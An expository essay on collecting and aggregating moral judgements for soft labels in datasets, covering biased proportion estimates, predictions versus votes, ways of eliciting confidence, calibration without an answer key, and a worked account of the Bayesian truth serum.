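People also overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones. When YouGov asked Americans to guess the size of 43 groups in the adult population, the average guess was 30% for gay men and lesbians (the true figure was 3%) and 21% for transgender people (0.6%). Weisberg's *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels*, a summary of a 2017 paper by Landy, Guay and Marghetis, attributes such errors to the ordinary way people misjudge proportions of any kind, rather than to prejudice or alarming news coverage. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*.

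On this account, people who are unsure of a proportion combine what they have noticed with a prior expectation, so their estimate falls between the two. One simple version uses odds, the share divided by one minus the share. If a rater gives equal weight to her observations and to a prior expectation of 50%, she reports the square root of the true odds. A true share of 98% has odds of 49, so she reports odds of 7, or 87.5%. A true share of 60% becomes about 55%.

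This kind of compression would distort a moral dataset most in scenarios where nearly everyone agrees. In the scenario where someone posts a partner's private messages for a laugh, only 2% of people find the act acceptable, but a soft label made from compressed predictions would put that share at 12.5%. A model trained on such labels would treat near-unanimous judgements as mildly controversial.

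Compression could explain much of the error in Riyadh, where the true share was 87% and people guessed about 80%. It can't alone explain the climate result, because pulling guesses towards the midpoint wouldn't move them from 69% to 43%. Something must also make people expect little support. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) models people who see a biased sample of opinion because they mix with others like themselves, and who then adjust what they see towards a prior expectation. If that expectation is low enough, people in the model underestimate support for a policy even though most of them support it.

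### When predictions beat votes

Even a biased prediction may be more accurate than counting votes when there are few raters, because a single vote gives so little information. We can compare the two methods by their *mean squared error*, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth. Let p be the true share of the population that would say "wrong", and suppose we draw n raters from that population at random.

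- If they vote, the mean squared error of the vote share is p(1 − p)/n.
- If they predict, the mean squared error of their average prediction is b² + s²/n.

Here b is the bias, the distance from the truth that would remain with unlimited raters, and s is the standard deviation of individual predictions. The formula holds if raters' errors are independent apart from the bias they share. Adding raters reduces the second term but not b², whereas the error of the vote share falls towards zero.

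In the running scenario, p is 0.60 and the average prediction is 0.72, so b is 0.12. Suppose that s is 0.20. Votes then have an error of 0.24/n, and predictions have an error of 0.0144 + 0.04/n. Predictions have the smaller error when n is below 0.20/0.0144, or about 13.9, so they are more accurate with up to 13 raters and votes are more accurate with 14 or more. These inputs are invented but not unreasonable, because they imply that a single prediction is typically off by about 23 points, which is similar to the 22-point average error of Krueger and Clement's students before feedback.

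The last column of the table below shows a third option. The project can replace the raw vote share, k/n, with Dawes's formula, (k + 1)/(n + 2), which pulls shares from small samples towards one half and needs no data beyond the votes.

| Raters | Raw votes | Predictions | Adjusted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2400 | 0.0544 | 0.0311 |
| 5 | 0.0480 | 0.0224 | 0.0253 |
| 8 | 0.0300 | 0.0194 | 0.0196 |
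| 9 | 0.0267 | 0.0188 | 0.0182 |
| 13 | 0.0185 | 0.0175 | 0.0140 |
| 14 | 0.0171 | 0.0173 | 0.0133 |
| 100 | 0.0024 | 0.0148 | 0.0023 |

With five raters, predictions have less than half the error of raw votes, but most of that advantage disappears once the project adjusts the votes. Predictions are then more accurate only with three to eight raters, and only slightly. Much of the apparent skill of a small group of predictors comes from giving moderate numbers, whereas each vote can only be 0 or 1. The adjustment helps votes here because 60% is close to one half. On the 98/2 item, it would make five votes considerably less accurate.

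The crossover point is sensitive to the bias. If the bias in the running scenario were six points instead of twelve, predictions would beat raw votes with up to 55 raters. With the climate poll's true share of 69% and bias of 26 points, and s again at 0.20, predictions would beat raw votes with only one or two raters.

Whether predictions beat counting votes also depends on how divided people are. Votes are noisiest when opinion is evenly split, so predictions can help most there. On the 98/2 item, a single vote has a mean squared error of only 0.0196. If predictions averaged 87.5% with a standard deviation of 0.10, a single prediction would have an error of 0.021, and the gap would grow with each rater added.

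A project can't estimate b from predictions alone, since raters who share a mistake will agree with one another. It can estimate b by collecting many votes on a sample of items and comparing them with the predictions. If the errors follow a regular pattern such as compression, the project can estimate the pattern from that sample and correct for it on the other items. Pluralistic ignorance is harder to correct because it varies from one subject to the next.

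### When the raters are not typical

So far we have assumed that the raters are a random sample of the population. Crowd workers and forum members rarely are, and this makes vote counts less accurate to a greater degree than it does predicted shares.

Suppose that 60% of the public would say "wrong" but 80% of the rater pool does. The vote share then settles at 80%, and adding raters doesn't remove the twenty-point bias. Suppose also that raters who say "wrong" predict on average that 80% of the public would agree with them, while those who say "acceptable" predict that 60% would say "wrong", a false consensus gap of twenty points. A representative pool would give an average prediction of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72%, as in the running scenario. The skewed pool gives 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76%. The skew moves the vote share by twenty points but the average prediction by only four, because it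 affects the average prediction only through the false consensus gap.

Predictions now have a bias of 16 points, compared with 20 for votes, and vary less from rater to rater, so they stay more accurate however many raters are added. If the pool leans the other way and only 40% say "wrong", the average prediction is 68%, and the skew partly cancels the raters' tendency to guess too high. A small skew changes little. If 66% of the pool says "wrong", votes still become more accurate than predictions at 14 raters.

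Elections offer the most favourable evidence for asking people to predict. Pollsters usually ask respondents whom they intend to vote for, but some surveys also ask who they think will win. The economists David Rothschild and Justin Wolfers compared the two questions using state-level data on American presidential elections. In the 77 cases where the answers pointed to different winners, the candidate most respondents expected to win did so 60 times. Respondents answered as if each had polled about twenty friends, and their expectations gave good forecasts even when the sample leaned heavily towards one party.

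Polling twenty random people about a 60/40 question gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.11. The 0.20 in the running scenario corresponds to polling six. Moral raters' predictions may well be closer in accuracy to a poll of six than to a poll of twenty. Voters hear about polls for months and talk about the candidates, whereas nobody publishes polls on reading a partner's messages. Naming a winner is also easier than estimating a share. The American annotators who predicted which abortion comments would offend other political groups would have done better by giving their own answers. A skewed pool is a reason to consider predictions, but on a polarised subject the predictions may introduce more error than the skew does.

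### Eight ways of putting the question

The comparison so far assumes that a voter gives one answer and a predictor gives a number. In *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2019) tested other formats with 1,960 crowd workers, who judged the emotion in photographs of faces on a five-step scale from negative to positive. The researchers chose 40 ambiguous photographs, collected 50 single-label answers for each from a separate group of workers, and used the spread of those answers as the target.

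Each worker used one of eight formats, which combined four kinds of answer with two points of view. Depending on the format, workers picked a single label, ticked every plausible label, ranked the plausible labels, or divided 100 tokens among the labels. They gave either their own view or the answers they expected from 100 other crowd workers. Chung and his co-authors scored the results by *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much weight must move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into another. They preferred this measure to KL divergence because it treats mistaking "negative" for "neutral" as a smaller error than mistaking "negative" for "positive". The same reason applies to a moral scale that runs from "very bad" to "very good".

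In the most efficient format, workers ticked every label they thought other workers would choose. Six of these answers gave a better estimate than ten ordinary single labels, so 40% fewer workers were needed. Each answer took longer, so working time fell by only 21.4%. When workers instead ticked every label that seemed plausible to them, it took eight answers to beat ten single labels, and working time fell by 3.2%.

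It is less clear how much of the gain came from predicting other people. When Chung and colleagues compared the formats at equal total working time, the two tick-all formats beat the single label, but asking workers for predictions instead of their own views made no significant difference. Predicting the single most popular label was no better than giving one's own.

Dividing 100 tokens among the labels did worse than ticking labels, even though it is the only format in which one worker could state the whole distribution exactly. Chung and his co-authors ruled out two explanations: token users identified which labels people would choose about as well as the others did, and they ranked those labels about as well as workers who gave only a ranking. They got the amounts wrong because they put their tokens on too few labels.

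The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which in their task is 0 when all five labels have equal weight and 0.8 when one label has all of it. Workers' token distributions averaged 0.62, and this hardly changed whether or not a photograph divided people. Ticking labels avoids the problem because every ticked label gets the same weight. Chung and his co-authors suggest that workers become attached to the first interpretation they notice, but they couldn't test this because they did not record the order in which workers chose labels.

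This error is the opposite of compression. The token users underestimated unpopular labels, whereas YouGov's respondents overestimated small groups. The format may explain the difference, because a respondent asked to estimate one named group can't leave it out, while a worker dividing 100 tokens among five boxes can easily leave some empty. If so, asking about each verdict separately and asking for a full distribution could produce opposite biases on the same moral scenario.

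The tick-all format is also only worth trying with more than two labels. If the only choices are "wrong" and "acceptable", a worker who expects any disagreement has to tick both, which gives a label of 50/50. The 60/40 item and the 98/2 item could then get the same label. A project with two verdicts has to ask workers for a number instead.

It is uncertain whether predicting others' answers would work for moral judgements, because people disagreed about the photographs due to their being hard to interpret. Chung and his co-authors expect their findings to hold where disagreement comes from such ambiguity. They doubt that predicting others' answers would help where disagreement comes from personal bias, such as when people judge whether a political speech is liberal or conservative. Some moral scenarios are ambiguous like the photographs, because the description leaves out facts that would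 resolve the disagreement. But people also disagree about acts that are described completely, and a rater then has to predict the views of people whose values she may not share.

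## Asking how confident a rater is

A poll can show whether a rater's prediction about other people was accurate. Her confidence in her own verdict is harder to check, partly because it isn't clear what the number means. Suppose she says it is wrong to read a partner's messages and puts her confidence at 70%. She could mean any of four things:

- There is a 70% chance that the act is wrong.
- She disapproves of it fairly strongly, though she disapproves of other things more.
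- She would probably give the same verdict if she thought about it again.
- She is certain that snooping without good grounds is wrong, but thinks there is a 30% chance that this person had good grounds.

The same rater can give very different answers under these four readings. She may be certain that taking a colleague's pen is wrong but hardly mind it. She may think there is only a 30% chance that eating meat is wrong, but that if it is wrong, it is gravely wrong. She may be very sure of a verdict that one good argument would overturn.

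A project that wants a probability should ask "How likely is it that this act is wrong?" and measure strength of disapproval on a separate scale. When raters doubt the facts, the scenario usually needs more detail, and a "not enough information" option would let them report those doubts separately from moral ones.

Stability is the easiest of the four to check, because researchers can ask the same question again. In *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), participants rated whether someone should act in sacrificial dilemmas, where one person's death would save others, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. On average, participants changed 49% of their ratings at least slightly, and in 14% of cases they no longer made the same judgement. People also have some insight into their own stability. *Individual Differences in Attitude Consistency Over Time* reports that, across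 several topics, people's beliefs about how stable their attitudes are predict how stable those attitudes actually are.

### Is there anything to be confident about?

A person can only have a credence in something that can be true or false. *Non-cognitivists* hold that a moral verdict is fundamentally an attitude, such as a desire that people not do something, rather than a belief about a moral fact. They therefore need to explain what it could mean to be 70% sure of a verdict.

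Michael Smith turned this difficulty into an argument against non-cognitivism in *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation* (2002). *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* (Lenman 2003) summarises it. Moral judgements vary in certitude (how confident the person is), robustness (how stable that confidence is as she learns more) and importance (how much she thinks is at stake). Desires seem to vary only in strength and in stability over time. If strength corresponds to importance and stability to robustness, nothing is left to correspond to certitude.

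Lenman replies that a person who wonders whether an act is wrong is wondering what an improved version of herself, perhaps cleverer and fully informed, would want her to do. Certitude is how confident she is that this improved self would have a certain desire, and importance is how strong she expects that desire to be. The view remains non-cognitivist because calling that self "improved" expresses an attitude. Lenman offers it as a counterexample to Smith's claim that no such account is possible, without claiming that it is true.

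Other replies, including *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists* (Sepielli 2012), identify certitude with some measure of motivation. Ridge once held a view of this kind but gave it up after objections from Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson (Ridge 2018, *Normative certitude for expressivists*). Desires have no maximum strength, so nothing corresponds to being 100% sure. And someone who falls in love acquires powerful new desires, which make her moral desires weaker by comparison. On Ridge's old view, this would make her less confident in all her moral judgements, which is absurd.

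Ridge now proposes that non-cognitivists adopt the usual account of credence, on which a person's credence shows in the bets she would accept. A literal bet on whether lying is wrong would be puzzling, because it is unclear what would count as winning. But whenever someone who believes that wrongdoers suffer in the afterlife tells a lie, she is betting that lying isn't wrong. An atheist who wants to do the right thing also has something to lose if she misjudges what that is. Ridge concludes that if non-cognitivism can meet its other challenges, it can account for credences as well as its rivals can.

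He also objects to accounts like Lenman's, which tie confidence to how likely a judgement is to survive further investigation. He argues that this is a sophisticated question many confident people have never considered, and that credence is closer to their willingness to rely on the judgement when something they value is at stake. The same rater could give different numbers when asked how likely the judgement is to survive and how willing they are to rely on it. A project can collect either number without settling the dispute, but it takes a side if it describes its labels as probabilities that acts are wrong.

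### Calibration without an answer key

A forecaster is *well calibrated* if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. If she gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on fifty, she is overconfident. A rater may be 70% confident in each of a hundred moral verdicts, but nobody can count how many are correct.

Checking raters' confidence against the majority's verdicts would make every confident dissenter look overconfident, including one who is right about a prejudice that most people share. Raters who learned of the check would also have a reason to report predicted agreement instead of their own confidence.

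Disagreement does allow a partial check for overconfidence, if we assume that each scenario has one correct verdict. In the running scenario, sixty raters say "wrong" and forty say "acceptable", so at most 60% of the votes can be correct. In the divided version of the group, the sixty have an average credence of 95% in "wrong" and the forty have an average of 20%, so the forty are on average 80% confident in their own answer. Average confidence in one's own vote is then 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89%. If a whole dataset looked like this, the raters would be overconfident by at least 29 points, whichever verdicts were correct. In the hesitant version, with averages of 77% and 47%, the same calculation gives at least seven points.

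This check can reveal overconfidence but can't confirm good calibration, because a hundred raters who are all 99% sure that an act is acceptable will pass it even if they are all mistaken. The check also assumes that the same verdict is correct for every rater, and someone who thinks that correctness depends on each person's values will reject that.

When outcomes are known, researchers can also test whether thinking harder makes people more accurate. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) asked people for a probability, had them work through parts of the problem, and asked again. Most (69%) kept their original number. Those who changed it improved their Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, by 0.05 on average. The same experiment with moral verdicts could show that people changed their minds, but not that their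 judgements improved.

### Predicting one's own verdict after reflection

One workaround is to ask about an event that can happen: "If you thought about this for an hour, how likely is it that you would still call it wrong?" The project can then give some raters an hour to think, record their verdicts and check calibration as usual. This comes close to Lenman's account of certitude, but replaces the improved self with a rater who has only thought for an hour.

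The resulting number measures how firmly a rater holds her verdict. A rater who never reconsiders can answer 100% every time and be perfectly calibrated. Paying for accuracy would make this worse, because a rater could report 100%, refuse to change her mind and collect the full reward. A proper scoring rule protects against exaggeration only when the person reporting can't influence the event.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected quick and careful judgements from the same people for *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. Careful judgements take a long time to collect, so they wanted to know whether an algorithm could predict them from a few careful judgements and many quick ones. Volunteers gave probabilities on two kinds of question. For one kind, they judged claims about quantities without looking anything up, such as whether a blue whale weighs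 less than 50,000 kg. For the other, they judged whether a politician's or journalist's statement was true, and could search the web.

Each participant had up to three chances to answer a question. For the estimation questions, they had 15 seconds for a fast answer, another 60 to revise it and a further 180 to give a slow one. For the political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Evans and colleagues collected 18,577 judgements from 619 people on the estimation questions and 7,974 from 594 people on the political statements.

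Fast answers were often 50% and moved towards 0% or 100% as people had more time. Fast answers that were already confident were less likely to change. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped.

To test the algorithms, the researchers measured the mean squared error in predicting people's slow answers to the estimation questions. Always guessing 50% gave an error of 0.138. The best algorithm's error was 0.098 with all the slow answers in the training data, and 0.112 with 97% of them hidden. Quick answers thus preserved about two-thirds of a modest improvement over guessing 50%. An algorithm that predicted the correct answer with full confidence had an error of 0.216, worse than always guessing 50%, because people were often still unsure or mistaken after several minutes.

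Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was poorly suited to testing because the fast and slow answers were too similar and they couldn't distinguish real differences between participants from noise. The questions were also factual, and nobody asked participants to forecast their own slow answers. A moral version would need to ask for that forecast and give people longer than a few minutes or some new arguments to consider. The dilemma ratings collected a week apart provide a baseline, since some verdicts change even when nobody has asked the rater to reflect.

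### A whole distribution from one rater

With more than two possible verdicts, a rater has to divide her confidence among several answers, which takes time. Collins and colleagues devised a shorter form for their photographs, each of which belonged to one of ten categories. They asked 248 participants for:

1. the most probable label and its probability;
2. if they wished, the second most probable label and its probability;
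3. every label that the image definitely was not.

A rule then assigns the remaining probability. For example, a rater might choose among four verdicts on the partner's messages: the snooper is at fault, the partner is, both are, or neither is. She gives 60% to "the snooper" and 25% to "both", leaving 15%, and she rules out "neither". A *uniform* rule would give 7.5% to each of the other two verdicts, including the one she ruled out. The rule that Collins and colleagues call *clamp* gives all 15% to "the partner is at fault". If a participant assigned all 100% to her top choices but didn't rule out every other label, clamp reserved a small amount for the labels still open.

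The form also asked participants to consider how "100 crowdsourced workers" might respond, so the answers may mix credence with predicted agreement. This does little harm with blurry photographs but could do a great deal on a moral question, where a rater's credence in an answer can differ widely from the share of people they expect to choose it.

Collins and colleagues trained image classifiers on these labels and compared them with classifiers trained on an older set, in which about 51 people per image each chose one label. The table shows each classifier's cross-entropy on held-out images from the older set. Cross-entropy penalizes giving low probability to labels that people chose, so lower is better.

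| Training labels | People per image | Estimated total time per image | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hard label each | 51 | 92 seconds | 1.293 |
| Top label with probability, uniform rule | 6 | 77 seconds | 1.320 |
| Top two labels, no probabilities | 6 | 77 seconds | 1.300 |
| Everything on the form, clamp rule | 6 | 192 seconds | 1.281 |

Six people filling in the form matched 51 people choosing a label, but the six took twice as long in total. The probabilities added little on this measure. Using only the two labels each participant found plausible gave 1.300, and using the whole form improved that by 0.019, well below the margins of error, which were at least 0.06. The gain was larger on the researchers' own held-out labels. The form's advantage over hard labels was clearest with only one or two people per image. The figures come from 2022 image networks trained from scratch,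 so they are mainly of historical interest.

Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, offer a theoretical reason why the plausible alternatives matter. They split a soft label's distance from the true distribution into two parts, one that depends on the probability of the chosen answer and one that depends on how the remaining probability divides among the other answers. They argue that extra information from an annotator is essential for the second part. But when the only options are "wrong" and "acceptable", the second part is always zero because there is only one other answer. The whole label then depends on the rater's confidence figure, and Collins and colleagues warn that different annotators may not mean the same thing by "50%".

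### Confidence as a bet

People might report confidence more carefully if they had to act on it. *Eliciting Confidence for Improving Crowdsourced Audio Annotations* (Méndez Méndez, Cartwright and colleagues, 2022) tested this by asking annotators whether a sound was present in recordings of city sounds. One group gave only their answer, another also stated their confidence, and a third chose between betting on their own answer and betting on a lottery.

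The lottery puts annotators' confidence on a common scale. If an annotator would rather bet on her answer than on a lottery with a 70% chance of winning, but would choose the lottery if the chance were 80%, her confidence is between 70% and 80%. She doesn't have to name a percentage, and it doesn't matter how much she likes money, because the prize is the same either way.

Both ways of asking for confidence produced better yes-or-no answers than not asking. Averaging graded labels instead of rounding them also allowed fewer annotators to produce results comparable to those from ten. The first finding suggests that asking about confidence may be worthwhile even if a project discards the ratings, perhaps because it makes people check their answers.

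Asking raters to state their confidence could transfer easily to moral labelling, but asking them to bet could not. Someone can settle a bet on whether a recording contains a siren by listening again, but the payouts in Ridge's bets on lying are imaginary. A project could settle moral bets by majority vote, but it would then be paying raters to predict the majority.

Méndez Méndez and colleagues also tried converting each person's confidence to a *z-score*, which measures how far an answer lies from that person's own average. This corrects for annotators who say "90%" about everything. With moral questions, it might also erase real differences in confidence, because a rater who doubts most of her moral verdicts would get the same average score as one who doubts none.

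### How other people's certainty changes a rater's

Confidence also depends on what a rater knows about other people's views. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses 54,827 verdicts from comments on 135 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The verdicts exclude those marked "INFO", which ask for missing facts. A language model classified how certain each commenter sounded.

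Each of the 2,159 participants judged whether the poster was at fault in two dilemmas and rated their confidence as uncertain, somewhat uncertain, somewhat certain or certain. Three groups then saw displays of a hundred human icons with percentages but no arguments. The most detailed display might show that 48% of commenters agreed with the participant, of whom 88% were certain, and that 52% disagreed, of whom 65% were certain. A control group instead labelled each dilemma with a topic. Everyone then answered again.

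Chen and colleagues counted a judgement as weakened if the verdict changed or confidence fell, and as strengthened if the verdict stayed the same and confidence rose.

| What participants saw | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How commenters divided | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The last column covers only the 1,924 of the 4,318 answers that started below "certain". More than half of all answers were already at the top of the scale, so four steps may be too few for soft labels.

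Among participants who saw only how commenters were split, 27.3% of judgements weakened when the participant was in the minority, compared with 7.9% when she was in the majority. Among those who saw only how certain commenters were, 18.5% weakened when the participant's side was less certain and 5.3% when it was not. When participants saw both, the certainty of commenters who agreed with them was still associated with less weakening, but the certainty of those who disagreed no longer had a clear separate effect.

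Chen and colleagues assigned the displays at random, so the displays caused the overall increases. They could not randomly assign people to hold minority views, and people who hold such views may differ in other ways. They also measured only immediate reactions. They do not claim that the revised judgements were better, since these dilemmas have no answer key.

Labelling projects should record a rater's confidence before showing her anyone else's answers. Even then, her confidence may partly reflect how much agreement she predicts. A rater who changes her confidence when she learns that she is in the minority had probably already taken account of her guesses about what other people think.

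### What an average confidence hides

The divided and hesitant groups in the running scenario have the same average credence. In a starker example, the soft label is 60/40 whether all 100 raters have a credence of 60% that an act is wrong, or sixty are certain that it is wrong and forty are certain that it is acceptable.

A simple identity separates the two cases. Let p be a rater's credence and m the group's average. Then

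m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The left side is the uncertainty in the soft label, which is greatest at 50/50. The first term on the right is the doubt within individual raters, and the second is the disagreement between them. The table also includes the two versions of the running scenario, with the simplifying assumption that everyone on the same side has the same credence.

| Credences in "wrong" | Average | Doubt within raters | Disagreement between raters |
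|---|---|---|---|
| All at 60% | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Sixty at 100%, forty at 0% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Sixty at 95%, forty at 20% | 0.65 | 0.093 | 0.135 |
| Sixty at 77%, forty at 47% | 0.65 | 0.206 | 0.022 |

Disagreement accounts for 59% of the uncertainty in the third row and about 9% in the fourth. A project that stores every rater's credence can calculate both terms, but its users cannot recover them if it publishes only the average.

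Even the full set of credences doesn't determine how sure the group should be. Suppose there is a fact of the matter, "wrong" and "acceptable" start out equally likely, and ten raters each give "wrong" a probability of 60%, each for an independent reason. Each reason favours "wrong" by odds of 1.5 to 1. Together they give odds of about 58 to 1, or a probability of 98%. If all ten rely on the same reason, the probability stays at 60%. The raters give the same answers in both cases. Even where a correct answer exists, votes and confidence together can't always identify it.

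## How the Bayesian truth serum scores answers

A project that pays raters for moral verdicts has no correct answers to check them against. It can pay a flat fee and hope for honesty, or it can compare raters' answers with one another. The simplest way to do this is to pay for agreement, as the coordination game does, but this gives raters in the minority a reason to hide their views. A rater who sees nothing wrong with reading a partner's messages, but expects 72% of people to disagree, can expect to match a randomly chosen rater 72% of the time by answering "wrong" and 28% of the time by answering honestly. Paying for agreement also discourages people from using what they know. Lehmann gives the example of someone who recognises the animal in a photograph as an Iberian lynx but does better by writing "lynx" because she doubts that others will recognise the species.

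Dražen Prelec proposed a way round this in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). His method, the Bayesian truth serum (BTS), rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. A rare answer can therefore score highly if people expected it to be even rarer.

### Two questions and two scores

Each rater gives her own verdict and predicts what share of raters will give each possible answer. Her score is

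ln( x̄(a) / ȳ(a) ) + α × Σ x̄(k) × ln( y(k) / x̄(k) )

Here a is the answer she gave, and the sum runs over all the possible answers k. The other symbols are:

- x̄(k), the vote share of answer k;
- y(k), her own prediction of that share;
- ȳ(k), the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of it;
- α, a positive weight that the organiser chooses.

The first term is the *information score*. It is positive if her answer was more common than predicted and negative if it was less common. Everyone who gives the same answer gets the same information score.

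The geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product. It is never higher than the ordinary average. In the running scenario, the predictions average 72% for "wrong" and 28% for "acceptable", and we can suppose the geometric means are 0.70 and 0.25. Geometric means needn't add up to one. As *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) points out, the geometric mean falls further below the average when predictions are more spread out, which raises the information scores.

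| Answer | Vote share | Geometric mean prediction | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 0.60 | 0.70 | ln(0.60/0.70) ≈ −0.15 |
| "Acceptable" | 0.40 | 0.25 | ln(0.40/0.25) ≈ +0.47 |

The second term is the *prediction score*. Leaving aside the weight, it is the KL divergence from the actual vote shares to her prediction, with a minus sign. The best possible prediction score is therefore zero, which she gets by predicting the shares exactly. A rater who predicted 50/50 gets

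0.60 × ln(0.50/0.60) + 0.40 × ln(0.50/0.40) ≈ −0.02.

With α set to 1, her total score is about 0.45 if she voted "acceptable" and −0.17 if she voted "wrong". A larger α gives more weight to accurate prediction.

When α is 1, the raters' scores add up to zero. In the running scenario, the information scores average about +0.10 and the prediction scores about −0.10. An organiser who doesn't want to collect money from raters can add a fixed amount to every score.

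### Why honesty pays

Anyone who saw the table in advance would vote "acceptable", whatever she thought of the act. But raters answer before they know the totals, and at that point each has a reason to expect the group to underestimate how common her own answer is.

The reason is Dawes's point that a rater's own view is evidence about other people's. A rater who says "wrong" and has no other evidence should expect two-thirds of people to say it too. She should also expect the third who disagree to predict that only one-third of people will say "wrong". She should therefore expect the average prediction to be 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or about 56%, which is below the 67% she expects to give that answer. Likewise, a rater who knows her view is unpopular may expect only 30% of people to share it, but she should expect the average prediction to be even lower.

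Prelec illustrates the logic with a coin that is either fair or always lands heads. Suppose both are equally likely and many people each toss the coin once in private. They report what they saw and predict what share of people saw heads. Someone who saw tails knows the coin is fair and predicts 50%. Someone who saw heads thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it always lands heads, and so predicts 2/3 × 100% + 1/3 × 50%, or about 83%.

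If the coin is fair, half the reports are heads, but the geometric mean prediction for heads is about 65%, because half the people predicted 83%. Heads then scores −0.26 and tails +0.55. If the coin always lands heads, every honest report is heads, everyone predicted 83%, and heads scores +0.18. Tails would have a vote share of zero and a score of minus infinity. The table shows the score each person should expect from each report.

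| What the person saw | Expected information score for "heads" | Expected information score for "tails" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +0.04 | −∞ |
| Tails | −0.26 | +0.55 |

Both do best by reporting what they saw.

The general proof relies on the logarithmic scoring rule. It assumes that everyone else is honest and that there are too many raters for one person to change the averages. The prediction score is then an ordinary logarithmic score, so a rater does best by predicting what she believes. The proof for the information score takes a few more steps.

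1. Call the actual distribution of verdicts in the population ω. The vote share of answer j is then P(j | ω), and a rater whose own verdict is k predicts a share of P(j | k).
2. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms. The information score for answer j is therefore the average, over all the other raters, of ln[ P(j | ω) / P(j | k) ].
3. By Bayes' rule, that ratio equals P(ω | j, k) / P(ω | k). The top is the probability that someone who knew of two verdicts, j and k, would give to the actual distribution. The bottom is the probability that someone who knew only of k would give it.
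4. The rater's answer affects only the top. Choosing an answer is therefore like submitting a forecast of ω and receiving the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Since that rule is proper, the best forecast to submit is the one she actually believes, and her true verdict is the answer that produces it.

### What Prelec proved

Prelec proved three theorems about the method. Two of them concern *equilibria*, which are patterns of behaviour in which no one can gain by being the only one to change.

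1. Honesty by everyone is a strict equilibrium for any positive α. If the others are honest, a rater expects to lose by giving any other verdict or prediction.
2. No other equilibrium gives raters a higher expected information score than the honest one does.
3. If α is 1 and everyone is honest, a rater's total score is the logarithm of the probability that her verdict led her to give to the actual distribution of verdicts, minus the average of that logarithm across all raters.

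The coin example illustrates the third theorem. If the coin is fair, people who saw tails had given a fair coin a probability of 1, and people who saw heads had given it 1/3. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. The total scores, information plus prediction, are +0.55 for tails and −0.55 for heads, which also differ by 1.10.

Organisers can thus rank raters by total score, but the ranking measures insight into what people think. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues observe in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (2019) that economists who are good at estimating how many colleagues will predict high inflation aren't necessarily good at predicting inflation. Likewise, a rater who scores highly on moral scenarios may understand public opinion well but have poor moral judgement.

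All three theorems depend on the following assumptions:

- The sample is large.
- Raters have a *common prior*, which means that before consulting their own views they all have the same beliefs about how opinion might be distributed.
- Everyone who gives the same answer draws the same inference from it about other people.

The raters must also care only about their expected score, as with any proper scoring rule.

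### When the same answer has different reasons

Prelec gives cases where the last assumption fails, such as a question about art put to a mixed group of experts and laymen. An expert and a layman may give the same answer but infer different things from it about everyone else's opinion, and laymen can then gain by misreporting. Asking about expertise too solves this, because an expert's "yes" and a layman's "yes" then count as different answers.

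Moral questions can have the same problem when people object to an act for opposite reasons. Suppose a judge sends a thief to prison for two years, and raters have to say whether the sentence was wrong or acceptable. Some think it was too lenient and others too harsh, but both say "wrong". Suppose also that the public is equally likely to be of two kinds:

| Opinion | If the public is punitive | If the public is forgiving |
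|---|---|---|
| Wrong, because too lenient | 60% | 10% |
| Acceptable | 30% | 70% |
| Wrong, because too harsh | 10% | 20% |
| Total saying "wrong" | 70% | 30% |

A rater who thinks the sentence too harsh should conclude that there is a two-thirds probability that the public is forgiving. But a forgiving public seldom says "wrong". If everyone else is honest, her expected information score is −0.17 for "wrong" and +0.04 for "acceptable", so she scores better by hiding her objection. Raters who think the sentence too lenient still do best by saying "wrong". The dataset would therefore lose only the objections that the sentence is too harsh, and nobody could tell from the labels. If the form instead offers "too lenient", "about right" and "too harsh", all three groups do best by answering honestly.

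Prelec's other case is a person with unusual politics who takes her own liking for something as evidence that most people will dislike it. A rater who expects only 10% of people to agree with her can still do best by being honest, provided that her own view raised her estimate from something lower. But honesty may no longer be her best strategy if her view lowers her estimate of how many people share it, because she then expects her honest answer to be less common than predicted.

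For moral questions, the more likely failure seems to be that people give the same answer for opposed reasons. The false consensus effect, which Krueger and Clement found on every statement they tested, suggests that most people treat their own view as evidence that others share it, although the averages could hide a few who do the opposite. But a form that offers only "wrong" and "acceptable" puts everyone who objects into one category. This does no harm if their reasons lead them to similar conclusions about other people. For example, someone who objects to reading a partner's messages because it invades privacy and someone who objects because it betrays trust might both expect many others to object. The risk is greatest for compromises, which people can object to from both sides.

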